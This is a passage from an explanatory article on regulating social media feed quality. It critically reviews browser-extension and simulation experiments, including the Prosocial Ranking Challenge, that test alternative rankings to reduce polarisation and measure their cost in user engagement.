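Supporters of regulation can reply that the law doesn't need a single definition of quality. A regulator could set a minimum standard that only the worst feeds would fail, require improvement from year to year, or just make platforms publish a figure for quality.

A floor works best where raters largely agree. Infowars, a conspiracy site, has a combined score of 5, while Fox News has 53. With a floor of 20, modest disagreement between raters would not change the result for either site. Such a floor would be defensible, but it would affect few posts, since most don't link to a news site.

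Enforcing a legal limit on false posts requires a measure that is accurate as well as consistent. The panel in the earlier example flags 6.5% of posts as false when only 2% are, so a platform would fail a 5% limit that it had met. An auditor could estimate and correct for this error by having fact-checkers recheck a sample of the panel's decisions.

Measuring the change from year to year avoids some of this difficulty. If the true share rose from 2% to 3%, the same panel would report a rise from 6.5% to 7.25%, so the direction would be right. This works only if the measure makes the same errors each year. In the health video example, the trend was excellent but was not evidence of better quality. An auditor could guard against this by mixing some of last year's posts into this year's sample, to see whether raters had become stricter, and by checking claims instead of counting signs of quality.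 Judging platforms by their trend also favors those that start with a terrible feed, because they can improve easily while those with a good feed have little room to improve.

Publishing a figure requires the least precision, because no fine depends on it. Its effect depends on other people, most obviously advertisers, acting on it. But the FTC's settlement forbids three of the largest advertising agencies to direct clients' money according to journalistic standards unless a client explicitly asks. A platform that could choose its own figure would choose a flattering one, so the regulator would have to name the measure, which would reopen the argument over definitions. Requiring several figures would make that argument less important, because the public could see feed A's strong sources next to its poor survey results.

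## Does a different ranking help, and what does it cost the platform?

Whichever measure of quality a regulator picks, a platform will ask whether it could rank any better and what it would have to give up. Comparisons with chronological feeds can't answer that, because most critics want a ranking designed for a purpose. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such rankings on real users. Most aimed to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, so they test quality as an effect on society much more than as accuracy. Some narrowed the gap slightly. The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but X may have lost nothing.

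### Re-ordering a feed inside the browser

Researchers can't install a new ranking at Facebook or X, but they can change what reaches a volunteer's screen. The volunteer adds an extension to a web browser, much like an ad blocker. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how it works on X:

1. The user opens X, and the page asks X's servers for posts. About 35 arrive at a time.
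2. The extension catches the reply before the page can display it.
3. It sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each one, for example for hostility.
4. The server puts the posts in a new order. It can also remove some or add others.
5. The extension hands the new list to the page, which displays it as usual.

The control group's posts go through the same process but come back unchanged, so both groups wait equally long. In an experiment on X with 1,256 people, the feed took about three seconds longer to load at first, and only 24 participants mentioned the delay. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame a challenge that had "seemed insurmountable", since it doesn't need the platform's help or approval.

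The extension can push a bad post down more easily than it can push a good one up, because it receives only posts that the platform has already chosen. If X chose them for predicted engagement, the researchers can pick the calmest of the 35 but can't reach calmer ones among the thousands that X rejected. Some teams get around this by adding posts from selected accounts or from other participants' feeds.

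The method has three larger gaps. It works on computers but not in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It changes the feeds of scattered volunteers, whose friends still see and share posts chosen by the old ranking. And politicians and publishers won't change what they write for a few thousand volunteers.

### Five rankings on three platforms

For the largest test so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. A panel of academics picked three. The organisers added two of their own, based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly paid for testing those two.

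| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
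| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, left, right and centre, up to 15% of the feed |

Only Diverse Approval is bridging-based ranking in the sense that it rewards approval across divides. The model estimated how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 for both, and the lower score set its priority. Nobody systematically checked the estimates against real Republicans and Democrats.

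The two "bridging" rankings judge a post by its wording instead. The second one uses this formula:

Score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

"Manipulation" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating and similar tactics. For example, a heartfelt post about a sick relative that blames immigrants for the hospital queue might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, which gives it a total of 0. A dull but polite post with 0.2 for bridging, 0.1 for manipulation and 0 for toxicity would total 0.15 and rank above it. Uprank Bridging, which ignores manipulation and toxicity, would put the heartfelt post first. In practice, both rankings moved a typical post by about 15 places in a list of 50.

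More than 250,000 Americans started a screening survey, but only about 17,000 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. Stray and colleagues gave each person either the platforms' normal feeds or one of the five rankings, with that ranking applied to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

The experiment lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but nobody had a new ranking for that long. The two bridging rankings started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. When the last survey went out in mid-January, people had had their new feeds for roughly three to four months, far longer than in most such studies.

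### A small fall in polarisation

The next table compares each ranking with the normal feeds. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
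| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

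A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a random person without one 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100 degrees, participants rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the narrowing would undo two and a half years of growth.

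The result is also fragile. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass a 5% test. The fall in polarisation passes that test but would fail one corrected for ten outcomes. The 1.5-degree result, taken alone, is not significant even at the 5% level. However, the researchers had announced beforehand that they would pool all five rankings, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

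Slightly more than half of the change came from people cooling towards their own side rather than warming to the other. Someone who now thinks a little less of both parties can be less polarised by this measure, though few people would consider them reconciled. Trust in other people generally rose slightly, which suggests that the change wasn't only disenchantment. Empathy with the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change.

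The ranking closest to Ovadya's proposal, Diverse Approval, had the smallest effect on polarisation. That is a poor first result for bridging by predicted approval, although the experiment was too small to show that any of the five rankings was better than another. The two rankings with a clear effect have little in common, since one only pushed down outrage and the other only added news.

### The price in users' own judgement

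People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences. The surveys asked people whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. This decline is better established than the fall in polarisation because it would still be statistically significant after correcting for ten outcomes.

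Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the loss in reported experience. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray writes that the team never had a chance to test the rankings on users and refine them, as a company would. He also suspects that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". Add News reduced polarisation the most, but users rated their experience of it the lowest. A regulator who wanted to reduce polarisation without worsening users' experience might prefer Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which lowered polarisation about as much with no clear loss in reported experience.

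Add News also failed at its main purpose, informing people. Its users were no better than others at telling true headlines from altered ones, though the test used only five headlines in each survey and could easily have missed a modest gain. Across all five rankings, participants who were not Democrats did significantly worse on the test than similar people with normal feeds. That may be chance, given how many subgroups there were, but it is worth investigating because four of the five rankings moved or replaced political posts that may have carried news.

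These results do not show whether the feeds became more accurate or more civil. The team had not yet analysed the text of the 196 million posts and comments it recorded participants seeing when it published them.

### Did engagement suffer?

The paper's full title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In *Another algorithm is possible*, a newsletter post that otherwise welcomes the study, Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He is right about the figures. Time on Facebook fell by only 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day, but participants spent less than six minutes a day there in the browsers that the extension tracked. In relative terms, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. YouTube measured a 0.5% loss of watch time from demoting "trashy" videos, so no company would dismiss a loss of 7%.

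Across the three platforms combined, time spent fell by about 2%. The margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 5% to almost no change, so the title overstates the result. A fair summary would be that the loss was modest and differed by platform. The researchers' more careful claim, that a ranking that is better for society is not always worse for business, holds for X.

The paper's tables also seem to contain a mistake. For time spent and for likes, shares and other actions, the results for all five rankings together match those for the two bridging rankings alone almost to the last digit. A plain average of the five gives smaller changes in time spent, with a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit, and a gain of 0.13 minutes on X. The directions stay the same, but the gain on X is less than half the reported figure.

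Nobody knows why X gained. Stafford guesses that X, unlike Facebook and Reddit, had favoured infuriating posts so heavily that people found the new feed a relief and stayed longer. Some people may instead have switched to X from the other platforms. The experiment changed all three feeds at once, so a user who found Facebook duller could open X. In one of the paper's checks, time on Facebook barely fell among participants who hadn't used X before the experiment, which fits this explanation. But X users may differ from non-users in other ways, such as caring more about politics.

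The gain on X also depended on a small number of people. When Stray and colleagues left out those who had used X for more than five minutes a week, they lost only about a tenth of their data, but the combined fall in time more than doubled. So for most participants, the new rankings reduced engagement somewhat. Because the three feeds changed together, the experiment can't show what would happen if Facebook alone changed its ranking.

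In an earlier experiment, reported in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments for several weeks. Time on Facebook fell by about a tenth. Hiding a post is harsher than moving it down, so it should reduce time somewhat more. Two of the researchers later worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Toxic posts hold people's attention on Facebook, so a company that moves them down should expect to lose some of it, at least at first.

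### Turning hostility down, and up

The evidence that a platform loses little by using a gentler ranking is somewhat better for X alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, describes a ten-day experiment in the summer before the 2024 election. The participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained some politics. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and about one in ten posts did.

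After three days of normal use, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. They didn't remove any posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that this was because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Another group saw more hostile posts than usual, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
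|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The study's great strength is that it found effects in both directions. A platform therefore has to consider what a harsher ranking is already doing to society, as well as what a gentler one would do. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on mood did not appear in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured how long the warmer feelings lasted.

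Stray and colleagues call their 1.5 degrees similar to this result, but they measured the gap in warmth towards the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. If only about half of the narrowing came from warmth towards the other party, the comparable figure is around 0.7 degrees, a third of what the ten-day study found. A week of intense treatment for people with political feeds may do more than months of milder treatment for a broader group.

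Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts were slightly less active on several measures, such as liking 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0%, and a sample of this size could have missed a real loss. But another finding suggests the loss might be small. Political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, X could demote the most hostile tenth of its feed and fill the space with moderate political posts without losing much engagement.

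### What people learn from a feed

A feed also shapes what people believe others think, and it can mislead them without containing any false statements. If the angriest tenth of users write most of the political posts at the top, readers may conclude that everyone is angry. William Brady's team at Northwestern University studied this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They used Bluesky, where outside developers can build feeds without an extension or a company's permission.

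They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third, a "diversified" feed, showed less from the accounts that engagement-based ranking usually amplifies. Brady told Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that this involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out whose voices people heard. But a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website also lists filters for toxicity and constructive dialogue, which do judge content.

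Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and politics than the diversified feed did, and left them worse at judging what other users considered normal. People with the diversified feed saw less contentious material and still enjoyed the platform. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media* describes the engagement feed as similar to those of X and Meta. But those companies rank posts by many other factors too, so the experiment is better evidence about ranking by engagement alone than about any feed they run.

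The chronological feed had similar benefits to the diversified one, so the study is stronger evidence against ranking by engagement than for the diversified feed. It also provides little evidence about cost, because participants were asked to use Bluesky for the full eight weeks, and a company needs to know whether they would have come back without being asked.

A calmer feed can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement led participants to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content. A bridging ranking reduced such content, but participants then underestimated how often others post some of it. For example, someone who never sees that many neighbours are furious about a hospital closure may underestimate the anger in their town.

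Improving accuracy may require a ranking designed for it. In a paper presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Jason Burton and colleagues compared ranking by engagement with bridging and with an "intelligence-based" ranking, which favours posts likely to make the group's judgements more accurate. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*. The intelligence-based ranking improved factual judgements compared with both engagement and a random order. In the paper, participants nevertheless rated the least accurate feed as the most insightful. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking by users' stated judgements, since people can sincerely believe a feed taught them a lot when what they learned was wrong.

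### Changing everyone's feed in a simulation

Experiments on volunteers leave out the wider network, so some researchers simulate it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a small platform with users played by a language model. Each user had a profile based on real American survey respondents and could post, repost and follow others. Although the platform had no software trained to maximise engagement, the users formed partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more extreme users gained more influence.

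Larooij and Törnberg tried six remedies, and none did much good overall. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent. Bridging weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts. They trace these problems to reposting. People repost what provokes them, and some of the new readers who see the repost follow the original poster. Provocative accounts therefore gain an advantage in the network, whatever order the feed uses.

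If that is right, re-ranking treats a symptom. It would also explain part of what Gauthier and colleagues saw on X, where accounts people followed under the algorithm stayed in their feeds after it was gone. But a simulation can show only that a mechanism is enough to produce a problem, not that it does so on Facebook. A language model asked to play a conservative from Ohio may produce a caricature, partly because it learned about partisans from their posts online. The results may also depend on how the simulated platform is built. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that Törnberg worked on as one reason to expect a different ranking to help.

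The simulation also can't be used to estimate the cost to the platform, because its users can't lose interest and leave. It is most useful for deciding what to measure in a real trial. A trial that tracked only polarisation could miss that most of the audience had shifted to a dozen accounts under the new ranking.

### Whether effects this small matter

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their rankings, for three reasons. The ranking would also apply on phones. People who became less polarised would share posts that are less polarising, which would improve their friends' feeds too. And politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

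The first reason is the strongest. If half of a participant's scrolling was on a phone, the extension missed that half, and the full effect might be about twice as large. The third reason could make the effect larger or smaller. A ranking that rewards compassion and personal stories gives politicians a reason to open their attacks with, for example, a story about a grieving mother. Even without such gaming, the team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If Facebook had adopted it, people would have learned to write longer comments.

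A change of ranking reaches everybody and costs little to keep running. Other ways of reducing polarisation, such as advertisements, quizzes and conversations with opponents, initially look better. They narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but their effects fade and someone has to reach each person separately. Stray calls the effects of a ranking change "permanent, and potentially compounding", which goes further than the evidence. In the experiment, the team found an effect while the new rankings were running, but did not report whether it outlasted them or grew.

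The researchers also think they measured the lasting response, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That fits YouTube, where watch time recovered by then, but not Facebook's test of its quality terms, where activity suffered only later.

A change of 1.5 degrees will not repair American politics, and no law should promise that it will. But preventing a small harm to many people can be worthwhile if the platform loses little by it. The loss looks fairly small on X, but on Facebook the same small benefit came with people spending less time there, which managers would fight to avoid. The 2020 experiments with Meta found no change in polarisation from a chronological feed or fewer reshares. What a ranking favours therefore seems to matter more than whether a platform ranks, though the comparison is loose because the elections and methods differed.

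### What a platform's own trial would settle

X has already changed its live ranking to give more weight to a user's predicted replies to friends' posts. 404 Media reported a drop in ragebait, but unless X kept a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether some of that drop came from a quieter month in the news.

A year-long trial that assigned rankings by country or language community would show how creators respond and would give friends the same ranking. It should cover phones as well as computers, and each platform should run its own trial so that users can't shift their time from one treated feed to another. The trial should report return visits and advertising revenue as well as minutes spent, because a user who scrolls less each day but stays for years may be worth more to the company.

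Size would not be an obstacle. With one survey at the end and people assigned individually, detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations takes:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.027² ≈ 21,500 people in each group

Distinguishing Add News from Diverse Approval, whose results differed by 0.033, would take about 14,400 people in each group. Stray and colleagues had 3,739 answers to their last survey, across six groups. They could work with so few mainly because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. A trial that assigned whole communities instead of individuals would need more people and, above all, many communities, because neighbours resemble each other. Facebook could still survey enough people in a day.

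Some of the Challenge's researchers are building GreenEarth, free software that will let Bluesky users choose or create feeds like the ones in the experiment. The researchers will then be able to see whether people want such feeds and keep using them, but not how the feeds would affect people who would never choose them, who may be the people whose hostility matters most.

A full trial would be most useful for measuring how much less time users spend on Facebook after a year. If most of the lost time came back, as it did at YouTube, the company would only have to wait, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to. If the loss stayed near 7%, Facebook would be unlikely to accept it voluntarily, and lawmakers would have to decide whether making the public slightly less hostile justified forcing the company to accept the loss.
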